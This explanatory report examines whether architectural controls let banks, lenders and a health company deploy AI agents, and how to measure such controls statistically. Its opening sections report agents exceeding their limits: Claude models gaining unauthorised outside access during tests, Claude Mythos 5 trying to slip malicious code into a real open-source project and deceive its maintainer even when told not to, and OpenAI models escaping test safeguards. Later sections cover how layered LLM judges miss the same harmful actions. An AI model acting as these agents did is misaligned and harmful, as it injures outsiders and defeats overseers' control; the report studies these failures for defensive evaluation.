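Reviewing old records can reveal failures that went unnoticed at the time. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company searched about 141,000 test transcripts in July 2026 and found three cases in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. In August staff found a fourth case, from January, among transcripts the search had missed. All four happened during security tests that were meant to be offline but had internet access because of a configuration mistake.

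### Tests need boundaries too

AISI had a more serious incident in July 2026, this time with internet access deliberately switched on. It was testing how well seven models could solve a security challenge on simulated networks. As its *Incident Report* explains, AISI had also switched off the developers' misuse filters to measure the models' full abilities. In ten of 122 runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

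Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of those actions, in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, it tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and to deceive the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

Mistakes in the test contributed to the incident. In some runs, a badly configured prompt led the agent to treat the challenge as unsolvable within the rules. In others, the agent had the instructions it needed and still went outside them. Nobody had told the agents not to act against outsiders. The behaviour had been going on for three days when AISI noticed it through general network monitoring, because AISI had no monitoring designed for the test. AISI then contained the incident within about an hour.

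A clearer instruction might have helped, but it would not have been a dependable boundary. Järviniemi and colleagues later replayed the incident in a simulation and edited the summary that Mythos 5 used to remember its earlier work. Even when they included up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test, the model continued the attack in every sample. When they also added a section telling it not to attack, it still attacked in three of 25 samples. An instruction in the main prompt might have worked better, but, like the bank's £100 rule, it would still have depended on the model following it.

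AISI paused its riskiest security tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that by October AISI had tightened internet access, introduced live monitoring and changed how it designs tests, and was resuming most of the paused tests. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected.

During tests, a bank should run the refund agent, and any agents it uses as attackers, on a separate copy of the system with invented customers, a dummy payment system and a mail server that cannot deliver outside the bank. Someone with the authority to stop a test should watch each one. A copy may not be enough on its own. When Jing ran dangerous commands against a copy, two of them still reached the live system and deleted a protected file. A check after each test caught the deletion, and Jing restored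 the file.

The bank loses some realism by testing a copy. If an administrator has given the live agent a database permission that the copy lacks, tests on the copy won't find it. The bank can compare the two sets of permissions, then run a few supervised tests on the live system, using accounts it owns and a payment limit of a few pounds.

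## Do these controls make regulated organisations able to deploy?

Even if the refund agent tests well, someone at the bank must accept the remaining risk before it goes into service, and that person can refuse. Advocates of architectural controls claim that these controls turn some refusals into approvals.

### What counts as enabling a deployment

Several people may have a say in whether an organisation deploys an agent. The risk owner, the executive who answers for the agent's losses, wants to know how large those losses could be. An internal auditor wants evidence of what the agent did. An insurer wants a ceiling on possible claims, and a supervisor wants to know that somebody can stop the agent. A control enables a deployment if one of these people would refuse the deployment without the control but accepts it with the control.

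Suppose the bank's risk owner rejects any system that could lose more than £20,000 in a day. The refund rule doesn't limit the day's total, so the bank adds a daily cap of £10,000, and the risk owner approves the system. The cap enabled the deployment because the risk owner would have rejected the system without it. Redaction may protect customers just as well as the cap protects the bank, but it did not enable the deployment if the risk owner would have approved the system without it.

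A control can therefore enable a deployment without making it safer. For example, an auditor might insist on a log that nobody later reads, which would enable the deployment but prevent no losses.

A stronger version of the claim is that regulated organisations cannot deploy agents at all without such controls. A single regulated organisation that deployed agents without them would refute it.

### The best case for the claim

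The consultancy Bain argues that legal and risk officers often refuse AI projects because they first hear of them at final approval, when they know little about the safeguards and gain nothing by helping. If the organisation sets minimum requirements in advance, the officers can discuss how to launch a project instead of whether to launch it. Bain considers automated controls built into the system the most effective kind.

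Its examples are weaker than its argument. One bank put risk specialists in its product teams and delivered faster, with fewer handoffs. An online bank gave staff short compliance training and saw fewer last-minute escalations. Both are anecdotes from a firm that sells advice, and neither involves software built around a language model. They are better evidence for consulting risk staff early than for building policy gates.

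The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) experience fits the claim more closely. It paused its riskiest tests after the July 2026 incident and began resuming most of them once it had improved its controls. However, AISI is a public body running tests, not a hospital or bank serving customers, and it redesigned the tests while it was improving the controls.

Controls can also make an agent easier to accept than the people it replaces. Staff forget to write down their reasons, or write notes that nobody else can understand. If a controlled agent leaves a fuller record, an auditor has reason to prefer it, as one American lender found.

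### A lender's identity checks

Guda and colleagues describe a consumer lender that must verify each applicant's identity, a duty known as Know Your Customer. It used to do this with automated rules and human reviewers, who handled about 100 cases a day. The median case took roughly two to three days. Reviewers worked across several systems and kept unstructured notes, so the lender could not always reconstruct its reasons for refusing an applicant. It therefore risked giving inaccurate reasons in its refusal letters.

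In the new system, one agent coordinates others in a fixed sequence:

1. They verify the applicant's identity document.
2. They fetch data from a credit bureau.
3. They check whether the lender's policy on bank transfers applies.
4. They determine whether the applicant needs extra verification.

Each stage passes structured results to the next. The coordinating agent then recommends that the lender pass, refer or reject the applicant, and gives its reasons. People decide the referred cases.

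About four in five cases now finish the same day. The rest go to reviewers and finish within a week, so some of those applicants may wait longer than before. The automated part can handle more cases without more reviewers, until it reaches the cost and rate limits of the outside services it calls. The review queue still grows with the number of referred cases.

Two of the controls were relevant to whether the lender could deploy. Before deploying, the lender had to prove where it processed customers' data and that the data stayed within the permitted boundary. Redaction helped meet that condition by keeping applicants' identities from the outside model provider, which is the account's clearest evidence that a control enabled the launch. The structured record satisfied the lender's internal reviewers, who needed accurate reasons for each refusal.

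The lender added other controls only after launch, so they cannot have enabled it. At launch, tool calls carried no case identifiers, and the agents used service accounts with far more permissions than their tasks needed. Internal auditors and access reviews later found these problems, and fixing them may have kept the system in service.

The faster decisions are even harder to credit to the controls. The lender introduced agents, a fixed sequence of stages, structured results and new controls in one project. An ordinary program that ran the same stages in order might have saved much of the time. No comparison group used the same agents with fewer controls. Some controls also slowed cases down, since redaction sent anything outside the fixed fields to a person.

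Guda and colleagues also built the system they assess. They report resolution times but not how many decisions were wrong before and after, and the lender keeps its production records confidential, so outsiders cannot check whether accuracy fell or whether later applicants were easier to verify. Records of the approval decision would be better evidence for the claim than resolution times, because they could show that an official refused the first proposal, which control the lender added, and why the same official then agreed.

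### Three failures

The account is unusually useful because it includes what went wrong.

In the first failure, the superseded policy stayed in use while its replacement waited for a reviewer's sign-off, a control meant to keep out bad policies. The new policy exempted applicants above a certain credit score from extra verification, so the delay raised a possible problem under consumer-protection law. Guda and colleagues are inconsistent about the order of events, because elsewhere they describe the sign-off step as the remedy that followed the failure. In either case, the step delays every policy change, which the lender deliberately accepted.

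The second was the work of adding case identifiers to tool calls, which required the lender to test and validate every altered tool again. An organisation that requires the identifier before it builds or buys any tools avoids most of this work.

The third failure stopped some applicants from ever becoming cases. For two-factor authentication, in which a person proves their identity in two separate ways, the system required both a working mobile number and a working email address. Roughly one in nine applicants had only one of these, typically because they had lost access to an old email account, and they could not continue however creditworthy they were. The lender considered an exception but judged a single channel too insecure for a credit product, and a separate recovery process would have cost more than the product could support.

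These applicants are separate from the one in five cases that go to reviewers. Of every 900 applicants, about 100 never enter the system, about 640 get a same-day result and about 160 go to a reviewer. The same-day share is therefore about 71% of all applicants, compared with 80% of cases that enter the system.

Guda and colleagues consider it unsettled what the lender owes the people it excludes. Amendments to Regulation B that took effect in July 2026 removed the federal "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination if it disproportionately harmed a protected group. State laws may still apply.

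### Nine agents at a health company

*Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes nine agents in production at a health technology company whose subsidiaries serve major hospital networks. The agents could run commands on their own machines, and their work included development, operations and security audits. Maiti is an executive at the health firm Commure and runs a security company.

The agents' first standard machine setup, dated 3 February 2026, had no firewall or other hardening. The company added a firewall and stricter file permissions on 16 February, then logs of outgoing connections on 9 March. Two days later, an agent that audits the others found four serious problems. One machine had 12 credentials in a file that loads at start-up, another had an exposed key for the model service, and any program on their machines could read two configuration files containing credentials. The company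 fixed all four problems that day. Less serious problems stayed open on two machines, while six of the nine machines had nothing above low severity.

Maiti's design has four layers: a sandbox, a separate program that holds the credentials, a list of permitted network destinations for each agent, and rules in the prompt about which text to trust. Maiti presents the design as deployed in the paper's abstract, but calls the first three layers a "migration target" when describing the machines. All nine agents already had the prompt rules, so the company had installed the layer that Maiti calls the most brittle before the three that do not depend on the model following instructions.

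The evidence of protection is also weaker than the abstract suggests. In the abstract, Maiti counts all eleven attack patterns from an earlier red-team study as covered, but the count in the analysis is nine. Maiti reached nine by matching each pattern to a layer, without running the attacks against the finished design. The deployment supposedly lasted 90 days, but the dated steps span about five weeks.

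This case refutes the stronger version of the claim, because a company in a regulated sector put agents into production before it built most of the controls. Those controls might still have persuaded a cautious hospital to become a customer, but Maiti reports no hospital or risk officer changing their mind because of them.

### What large banks restricted in autumn 2026

That autumn, banks imposed restrictions on agents they run themselves, like the refund agent, and on outside agents that customers use to operate their own accounts. News reports can make these two kinds of restriction sound like one.

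Several large and mid-sized American banks tightened limits on their own agents, according to Reuters' *Some U.S. banks tighten AI-agent controls on concern about models escaping safeguards* (2026). They did so in response to incidents in which experimental OpenAI models escaped their test safeguards and gained access to systems at the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. Unnamed sources said banks were separating agents from critical systems, restricting their credentials, keeping passwords and records out of their reach, and isolating test environments. Banks were also limiting how long an agent can keep working and preparing to operate without it if they have to shut it down.

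Most of these measures are command or data boundaries. They let a bank keep using an agent after a scare by limiting what it can do, which fits the modest version of the claim. But one source said the Hugging Face incident made banks more reluctant to adopt the latest models, so the limits did not remove all reluctance.

Banks have made different choices about AI tools for their staff. PYMNTS's *Goldman Benches Its Vibe Coders While BNY Lets Everyone Build* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs encouraged bankers and traders to build their own applications, then restricted AI coding tools largely to engineers and quantitative specialists, citing productivity and risk management. BNY runs more than 400 AI-enabled solutions through Eliza, a centrally governed internal platform. The Japanese bank MUFG built its own alternative to Claude Code. Deutsche Bank gives coding assistants to more than 15,000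 developers and holds them responsible for the code they submit.

BNY's example suggests that a controlled platform can support wide use. But Deutsche Bank reached many developers while relying at least partly on personal responsibility, and neither example shows what either bank would have done without its chosen control.

Customers' outside agents raise a different problem, because the bank does not control the software. A customer typically gives an agent their username and password, and the agent logs in as the customer. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that Morgan Stanley had begun blocking such agents and that JPMorgan, Bank of America and Citi were restricting them. Daly (2026), in *Why Major Banks Are Reining in Agentic AI*, reports that Wells Fargo had also restricted or blocked them.

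JPMorgan's chief executive, Jamie Dimon, said that letting in any outside agent would be "just too risky for clients and for JPMorgan" (Dunya News, *US banks are blocking third-party AI agents access to customer accounts*, 2026). He set out the bank's position in its earnings discussion on 13 October, according to Faridi's *JPMorgan Chase Restricts External AI Agents From Directly Accessing Customer Bank Accounts* (2026).

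It is unclear how often outside agents misbehave. Mills's sources described agents that seemed to act independently of their users' instructions, but many banks cannot tell whether the customer directed an action. Morgan Stanley said it had seen no rogue agents on its platforms. Richard Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said its daily reports showed few blocked agents. He also said Schwab wanted control over "authentication and the experience", which is partly a commercial reason for keeping other companies' agents out.

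Banks' treatment of read-only access is good evidence for the claim. Mills reports that most banks have authorised, or are moving towards, read-only access, which lets an outside agent see a customer's finances but not act on them. Budgeting apps such as Quicken already have it. So banks that refuse to let outside agents move money will still admit them behind a command boundary, though the agent is then much less useful to the customer.

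A better identity system might persuade banks to let agents do more. Andrew Shikiar, chief executive of the FIDO Alliance, which sets authentication standards, told Daly that banks are right to limit agents until those agents can carry verifiable credentials. These would show who authorised an agent and what it may do. The alliance is developing standards for such credentials, so Shikiar has an interest in banks requiring them.

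### What surveys say about obstacles

Deloitte's *North American CFOs express concerns about AI governance and risk management* (2026) reports on the firm's second-quarter survey, in which finance chiefs' greatest concerns about AI governance were uncertain costs, transparency and managing risks. Logs and boundaries could help with transparency and managing risks, but building and testing them adds to the uncertain costs.

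The Bank of England and the FCA, which have less stake in the results, surveyed 118 UK financial firms in 2024. The firms named data protection and privacy as the largest regulatory constraint on their use of AI, and the safety, security and robustness of models as the largest non-regulatory constraint. Only 2% of their AI uses made fully autonomous decisions. The survey predates most agents, and the authorities have since run a fourth survey, the Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), so the ranking of constraints may have changed.

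Controls address both sets of concerns, so the claim is plausible. But a firm can name security as its main obstacle and still refuse a very secure agent because it costs too much. Firms can also go ahead despite their concerns. Noto (2026), in *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance*, reports that banks are rushing to use AI in decision-making while governance and risk oversight lag behind.

### Other reasons to deploy

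Competition could explain Noto's account. A bank that expects its rivals to answer customers in minutes may launch an agent whether or not its controls are ready. Bain itself warns that moving too slowly is a strategic risk. Competition explains why a bank's business managers want an agent, but it doesn't by itself explain why the risk owner agreed. Outsiders can't tell from the launch whether that person relied on the controls or gave in to pressure.

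Cost savings could have a similar effect. The lender's system handles more cases without more reviewers, which would appeal to any lender with a growing queue. Alexander and Xiao (2026), in *An agentic bank?*, advise scepticism about banks' claims to have adopted AI, because the industry has no clear definition of adoption and no agreed way to measure the return. Banks may therefore be acting on savings they expect but have not yet measured. Without a clear definition, it is also harder to show that banks with better controls adopt more AI, since two banks may count different things as adoption.

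Weak enforcement more directly challenges the claim that controls make deployment possible, because it would mean that nobody was going to refuse deployment anyway. American guidance on model risk excludes agents, and examiners now have a higher threshold for criticising banks. But *Banking Watchdogs Ramp Up AI Scrutiny as Stability Fears Mount, Sources Say* (Anand, Seers and Reggiori Wilkes, 2026) reports that three top American regulators, including the Federal Reserve, were asking banks whether they could control increasingly autonomous systems. European supervisors were pressing banks to improve their recovery plans. If a bank builds controls to answer such questions, enforcement and controls are parts of the same explanation.

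Better models are the hardest alternative explanation to rule out. A newer model completes more tasks and resists more attacks, so a risk owner might accept an agent in 2026 that seemed hopeless in 2024, even with the same gate around it. Models and controls improved over the same period, so the lender's before-and-after figures cannot separate their effects. However, the banks' reaction to the Hugging Face incident is evidence against this explanation, because a more capable model made some banks less willing to adopt and led them to demand tighter limits.

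Researchers could separate these explanations if organisations kept records of the projects they refused. A bank could list each rejected agent, the stated reason, and what had changed when it approved a later version. If approvals usually followed a new control while the model and the competitors stayed the same, the claim that controls enable deployment would have much better support.

### Objections to making deployment easier

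Some critics might accept that these controls enable deployment and object to them for that reason. A use can be unsuitable even when the gate works and the log is complete. The lender's audit procedure could certify every case as fully reconstructable even though one applicant in nine had no case to reconstruct. Approval papers full of technical safeguards may draw a committee's attention away from these applicants.

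The committee could judge an agent's purpose before its controls, and reject even a well-controlled agent, but this works only if somebody asks about the people outside the system. At the lender, staff noticed the exclusion but kept the design because an exception would have cost too much, so better logs would not have changed their decision.

Controls may also encourage an organisation to take more risk. Suppose the refund agent handles 1,000 refunds a day, averaging £40 each, and gets 0.5% of them wrong. The bank loses £200 a day. A new check cuts the error rate to 0.1% and the loss to £40 a day. This encourages the bank to give the agent 4,000 refunds a day, averaging £80 each. At the same 0.1% error rate, the bank now loses £320 a day, more than it did before it added the check.

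Economists call this risk compensation. Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that American drivers had responded to safer cars by driving less carefully, but later studies of seat-belt laws found smaller effects or none. Nobody has shown how strong the effect is among banks that deploy agents, and in autumn 2026 the banks Reuters described were reducing their agents' freedom. The larger loss may be worthwhile, because the bank is serving four times as many customers. The risk owner should decide openly whether to accept it, by setting a limit on total losses and requiring a new approval before the agent's work expands.

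A third objection is that expensive controls favour large firms. If a control system costs £500,000 a year, a lender with 100 cases a day pays about £13.70 per case, and a lender with 10,000 pays about 14p. The costs also recur. Chris Dimitriadis of ISACA, a professional association for technology auditors, told Daly that companies should reassess their controls when they update a model, connect a new tool, change a prompt or widen an agent's mandate. Dimitriadis would scale the reassessment to the risk, but even a small review needs staff who understand the system.

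Shared software can reduce the disadvantage. Maiti released the health company's designs and audit tools as open source, and Guda and colleagues released a reference version of their controls. A small bank can also buy a finished system, but it would then depend on the supplier and would still have to find out what the agent can access. Its cheapest option is to give the agent less power. An agent that drafts refunds for staff to send doesn't need a payment credential, a refund gate or a test of whether a hostile email can trigger a payment without a person's approval. Some disadvantage would remain, because the small bank would save less staff time than a large competitor whose agent pays customers directly.

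## How can an organisation tell whether the controls reduce risk?

A risk owner who approves an agent because of its controls may be wrong that they reduce risk. The refund agent's £100 approval limit could pass every audit and still save the bank nothing, for instance if dishonest customers learn to claim £95.

### Four questions about one control

The bank can ask four questions about the limit, each harder to answer than the one before. Is the limit in the gate's rules? Did every refund above £100 have an approval before the money left? Does the limit stop the failure it targets, which requires reviewers to refuse bad refunds? Does total harm fall once the bank counts the £95 claims and the honest customers who waited longer?

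| Question | Audit report | Red-team result | Incident and loss data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | Yes | Only if an attack runs into it | No |
| Does it operate? | Yes, for the period and cases sampled | Yes, on the system tested | Only when a loss exposes a lapse |
| Does it stop its target failure? | Rarely | Yes, for the kinds of attack tried | Partly, because unnoticed failures are missing |
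| Does total harm fall? | No | No | Yes, given a sound comparison |

An auditor who finds a recorded approval for each of 200 sampled refunds has good evidence that the limit operates. The approvals don't show whether the limit reduces risk, because the records would be the same if the reviewers had agreed to everything.

A test may also check less than its score suggests. Huang (2026), in *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, analysed 456 recorded runs of a simulated telecoms support agent. The benchmark scores the final outcome, and 231 runs failed. In one run that passed, the agent read that a line's contract had ended but restored the line anyway, against the rules. A program that checked whole runs against the rules raised the number of flagged runs to 391, and two further methods raised it to 407. Huang does not treat the remaining 49 as compliant, because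 each method checks only some of the requirements.

### The harm and the comparison

An evaluation should therefore start with a list of harms in units the bank can count. For the refund agent, these might be pounds paid to people who were not entitled to them, pounds withheld from customers who were owed them, customers whose details reached someone else, and days of delay. The list needs to include withheld money because a gate that refused every refund would prevent every wrong payment.

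Next, the bank has to decide what to compare the controlled agent with. The check cut the agent's wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.1%, but suppose that clerks used to get 0.3% wrong. The bank should compare the agent with and without the check to decide whether to keep the check, and compare the agent with all its controls against the clerks to decide whether to use it at all. The first comparison isn't enough to justify using the agent, because a check can greatly reduce an agent's errors and still leave it with a higher error rate than the clerks.

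### Adding and removing one control at a time

The cleanest way to measure a control is to run the same cases with it on and with it off, keeping everything else the same. Because both runs use the same cases, the control can't look effective merely because it was tested on easier attacks.

Suppose the bank sends its 300 hostile emails to a test copy of the agent with a new check switched on, and again with it switched off. Most emails fail both times, which reveals nothing about the check. Nine succeed only when the check is off. Two succeed only when it is on, because the model does not answer identically every time. McNemar's test uses just these 11 emails. If the check made no difference, each change would be as likely to go one way as the other, like the toss of a coin. The chance of a split at least as uneven as nine to two is

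2 × (1 + 11 + 55) / 2¹¹ ≈ 0.065.

The figures in the brackets are the numbers of ways to get no heads, one head or two heads in 11 tosses. Doubling includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. The nine-to-two split does not meet the usual 5% standard, so the bank has not yet shown that the check works.

Jing's test of the real sandbox left much less doubt, because all 45 commands whose result changed ran only with the sandbox off. The chance of that under the same assumption is 2 × (1/2)⁴⁵, or about 6 in 100 trillion. This probability does not measure the size of the effect, so Jing also reports that the sandbox stopped 51% of the 88 commands.

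The test cases have to include the failure that the control targets. When Jing added the executor's second check of an approved file, the check changed none of the 117 decisions on disguised commands, because those commands do not alter files after approval. That test alone would not have shown that the check is useful.

Removing controls one at a time can mislead an evaluator when two controls overlap. If the gate and the payment system would each stop a refund to the wrong card, switching off only one changes nothing, and the evaluator might conclude that the bank needs neither. The bank should also test each control alone and test with both switched off.

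### Uncertainty, repeats and delay

The simplest formula for a confidence interval adds and subtracts about two standard errors, but it breaks down near zero. Jing's policy gate, without the sandbox, refused none of 54 normal tasks, and the simple formula gives a range of 0% to 0%, as if 54 tasks had settled the matter. The Wilson interval avoids this. For a rate p observed in n cases, its ends are

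(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n),

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With p = 0 and n = 54, the interval runs from 0% to 6.6%. For the six false denials that Jing counted with the sandbox on, it runs from 5.2% to 22.2%. A bank that handles 1,000 legitimate requests a day could therefore expect anything from about 50 refusals to more than 200.

The bank should run each case several times, but it shouldn't count repeated runs of one email as separate emails. How an evaluator combines the runs can also change the result. In Jing's tests, Claude Opus 5 failed to carry out normal tasks in 12% of individual calls, but it failed only one task in 30 (3.3%) by majority vote over five calls. Both rates are correct, so a report has to state which one it gives.

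The bank should measure delay with the same care. Jing first timed the gate with an empty log, and it took 4 to 6 milliseconds. Once the log held 50,000 lines, finding a new approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest record took 676. A better search method found the new approval in under a millisecond but still took 228 milliseconds to find the oldest record. These delays are too short for customers to notice, unlike a two-day wait for a reviewer. An average can hide such long waits, so the bank should also report how long the 5% of customers who waited longest had to wait.

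### When two layers miss the same cases

Most organisations use several controls in the hope that one will catch what another misses. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) states that if the controls fail independently, the chance that an attack gets past all of them is the product of their miss rates.

Suppose the bank also has an agent that pays suppliers' invoices, which are larger than refunds. The bank expects 50 harmful attempts a year, such as false invoices, at £20,000 each, so without controls it would lose £1 million a year. A policy gate misses 10% of harmful payments, and a reviewer checks every payment the gate allows. In tests on all kinds of harmful payment, the reviewer missed 20%.

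If the gate and the reviewer fail independently, 0.10 × 0.20 = 2% of harmful payments go out, and the expected loss is one payment, or £20,000, a year. But if the reviewer misses 70% of the payments that the gate missed, 0.10 × 0.70 = 7% go out, and the expected loss is £70,000 a year.

Both figures for the reviewer can be true, because someone who misses 70% of the cases the gate misses and about 14% of the rest misses 20% overall. But the gate has already blocked the rest, so only the 70% figure matters in use. The bank should therefore test its reviewers on cases the gate misses.

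*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured this kind of overlap on 560 agent actions that a control should have blocked. One layer was a set of 174 fixed rules, and the others were language models acting as judges.

| Pair of layers | Each layer's miss rate | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |

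Yang converts these results into a number of equivalent independent layers,

n = ln(P) / ln(g),

where P is the share that both layers miss and g is the geometric mean of their own miss rates, √(p₁p₂). Two independent layers give 2. If two equally accurate layers miss exactly the same cases, the result is 1. The two judges come to 1.3 layers, and the rules and the judge to 2.1. The bank's gate and reviewer, in the gloomier version, come to about 1.4.

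Using a second judge from another company did not help much. A DeepSeek model overlapped with the other judges about as much as judges from one vendor overlapped with each other. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in software decades ago, when separately written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites a recent version of the experiment with AI-written programs, in which a majority vote among five gave less than half the expected gain in reliability. Layers can fail together even without a shared design flaw, because some cases are harder for all of them.

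A layer's accuracy on its own is also a poor guide to how much it adds to the other layers. When Yang added rules for cloud services to the fixed rules, the miss rate of the fixed rules fell from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the new rules caught nothing that any group of three judges had missed. A crude list of 50 patterns missed 86% of harmful actions on its own, but caught two or three cases that each group of judges had missed.

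These results give limited support for combining fixed rules with other kinds of control. Yang detected no overlap between rules and judges but had too few joint failures to establish independence, and no attacker adapted to the layers. On one set of actions, mostly in cloud services, the rules missed 53%, so even if the layers were independent, the other layer would have to catch more than half of the attacks on its own.

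Yang also did not test a human reviewer. A person and a fixed rule work very differently, which should reduce the overlap in their errors, but a bank can easily reintroduce it. If the gate and the reviewer both rely on a supplier record that a fraudster has altered, both will approve the payment. Showing the reviewer "all checks passed" also encourages them to approve a payment that the gate wrongly passed.

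Yang's study had no human reviewers, so Yang had to decide whether to count a judge's referral to a person as a catch, and the choice reversed five conclusions. One judge allowed eight of the 560 harmful actions and referred 47. Its miss rate is 1.4% if every referral counts as a catch and 9.8% if none does. A bank can instead use the share of harmful referrals that its own reviewers catch. The combined miss rate is about 2.3% if they catch 90% and about 6.5% if they catch 40%.

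### Is the second layer worth its cost?

The bank also has to count what the controls cost. Suppose the gate refuses 200 of the invoice agent's 20,000 legitimate payments a year, and each refusal costs £150 in staff time and late fees. The gate costs £40,000 a year to run and the reviewer another £50,000. For simplicity, we assume the reviewer refuses no legitimate payments.

| Annual cost | No controls | Gate only | Gate and reviewer, independent | Gate and reviewer, overlapping |
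|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful payments | £1,000,000 | £100,000 | £20,000 | £70,000 |
| Refused legitimate payments | £0 | £30,000 | £30,000 | £30,000 |
| Running the controls | £0 | £40,000 | £90,000 | £90,000 |
| Total | £1,000,000 | £170,000 | £140,000 | £190,000 |

The gate is clearly worth having. The reviewer saves the bank £30,000 a year if the two layers are independent and costs it £20,000 if they overlap, so the case for the reviewer depends on the degree of overlap, which few organisations measure. Even if the layers overlap, the bank might want a reviewer so that someone is accountable for the payments, or because a single loss could be much larger than £20,000. It should then give that as the reason, since the expected saving would not justify the post.

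The figures in the table depend on guesses about the number and size of attempts, so the bank should redo the calculation with 20 attempts and with 200. With 20, even an independent reviewer would save only £32,000 a year, less than the reviewer costs.

### Measuring a system in service

The bank invents its test cases, and real customers will send others. Before it lets the agent pay anyone, the bank can learn from real complaints through shadow operation, in which the agent reads them and proposes refunds, but clerks decide every case without seeing the proposals. When the agent and a clerk disagree, a third person judges the case without knowing which answer came from the agent. The bank can try out a new gate rule the same way, by recording what the rule would have refused without enforcing it. This is probably the cheapest way to find false denials. However, shadow operation cannot show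 how customers would react to the agent's decisions, or what fraudsters would do once they learned that software was paying refunds.

An organisation can use a staged rollout to test its controls at limited risk. For example, a bank might give the agent 5% of customers, chosen at random, and leave the rest with clerks. The choice should be random because branches that volunteer for a trial may be unusually careful, which would skew the comparison. The bank can test a new check the same way, by first applying it to a random half of customers.

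Rarer harms need larger trials. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in wrong refunds from 0.5% to 0.1%, the bank needs about 2,900 refunds in each group. At 1,000 refunds a day, two equal groups reach that number in six days, but a group that gets only 5% of the refunds takes about two months. Someone also has to establish which refunds were wrong, which is hard because wrong refunds usually looked right at the time.

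The bank should keep planting false proposals after the trial, because reviewers' attention may change. If reviewers catch 54 of 60, the Wilson interval for their catch rate is 80% to 95%. The planted cases should resemble the proposals the gate misses and arrive at all hours, including the end of a long shift. If reviewers learn to recognise the planted cases, the measured catch rate will be too high.

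Near misses are harmful actions that a control stopped, such as a refused call to pay a stranger's card. They are far more common than losses. The invoice agent's gate would stop about 45 harmful payments a year, while between one and four would go out. A rise in near misses may mean more attacks, a worse model or a gate that has become better at spotting harmful calls. The bank should therefore divide the count by the number of cases and examine the refused calls. It should investigate a fall to zero as carefully as a rise, because calls may have stopped going through the gate.

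The bank can measure time to detection by introducing a harmless fault, such as a burst of marked refunds between its own test accounts, and timing how long staff take to stop the agent. If nobody notices within 30 days, the bank should record the result as "more than 30 days" and include it in the figures. If such results were left out, a bank that missed the hardest faults would appear to detect faults fastest.

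### Why incident counts mislead

Even after a full year, the bank may not be able to tell from its losses whether its invoice controls are independent. It should expect one harmful payment a year if they are, and 3.5 if they overlap. The chance of exactly two is a little under one in five in both cases, so a year with two harmful payments would not help the bank decide between them. After three years the expected totals would be 3 and 10.5, which are much easier to tell apart, but by then the bank would have replaced the model, perhaps several times.

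Model changes can be hard to spot. Yang asked for Claude Opus 5 in 112 batches of test cases and got Claude Opus 4.8 in 50 of them. In 36 of those 50, the only sign was the version recorded with each call. The switch affected 79% of the harmful actions in one test set and 32% in another, so it could have been mistaken for a difference between the sets. A newer version is not always safer. As a judge, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 harmful actions, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 21 in one collection and 38 in another. The bank should repeat its control-removal tests whenever the version in the log changes.

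Incident counts also leave out whatever nobody reported. Two separate methods of finding errors can give a rough estimate of how many are missing. Suppose that in one month, customers' complaints reveal 30 wrongful refusals, a routine check against the fee records reveals 20, and 10 appear in both lists. The check found a third of the cases that customers complained about. If it also found a third of all cases, there were 60 in total, and 20 remain unknown. This estimate, too, assumes that the two methods are independent. If both find the obvious errors and miss the subtle ones, the true total is higher.

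Better detection can increase the number of recorded incidents even when an organisation has become safer. In the short term, American hospitals that attested to meeting federal standards for electronic records had fewer breaches by outsiders than similar hospitals. Their accidental internal breaches rose at first and fell later. A hospital might have abandoned its controls if it had judged them by the first year's internal breaches.

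Finally, a control may shift harm to somewhere the organisation does not measure it. The check on the refund agent cut its losses from £200 to £40 a day. If fraudsters switch to the telephone line and losses there rise by £90 a day, the bank has saved £70 a day rather than £160. It should add up refund losses across email, telephone and branches. It should also follow up people who never appear in its case records, like the lender's applicants who could not complete two-factor authentication.

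### What breach and insurance data show about older controls

The closest evidence on outcomes concerns ordinary security controls, which organisations have used long enough to accumulate records of breaches and insurance claims. *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* (2024) reviews 18 studies that link controls to outcomes at organisations facing real attackers. Two kinds of measure consistently ranked highest: reducing the attack surface, for example by closing unused network ports, and installing security updates quickly. In one study, by the insurance broker Marsh, organisations that had hardened their systems were 5.58 times less likely to make a claim. Tight management of privileged accounts ranked second, at 2.92 times, followed by two kinds of monitoring.

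These results are mildly encouraging for agents, because command boundaries and least privilege also reduce what an attacker can reach. But exposure can matter more than controls. In a study of web-hosting companies, the number of addresses and domains that a company managed explained 71% of the variation in abuse of its network. Dozens of security indicators explained another 3%. Similarly, a bank that triples the number of accounts an agent can access may lose more than a new check saves.

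How an organisation uses a control seems to matter more than whether it has one. Multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, cut the risk of compromise by 99% for individual Microsoft accounts. But in Marsh's comparison of whole organisations, it had the smallest effect of the eleven controls. Incomplete adoption may explain the difference, since an attacker needs only one unprotected account. The organisations in Marsh's data may also have faced more determined attackers. The review concludes that laws requiring particular controls are unlikely to reduce risk by themselves.

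Later data show a similar pattern. Marsh McLennan's *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025) reports that each additional 25% of computers with intrusion-detection software was associated with a further 10% fall in the likelihood of a breach. Risk & Insurance's *Analysis Reveals Cybersecurity Controls That Reduce Breach Risk* (2025) adds that 91% of organisations now have such software, so having it no longer sets a firm apart. An agent's controls have similarly partial coverage if a gate checks only nine out of ten payment routes.

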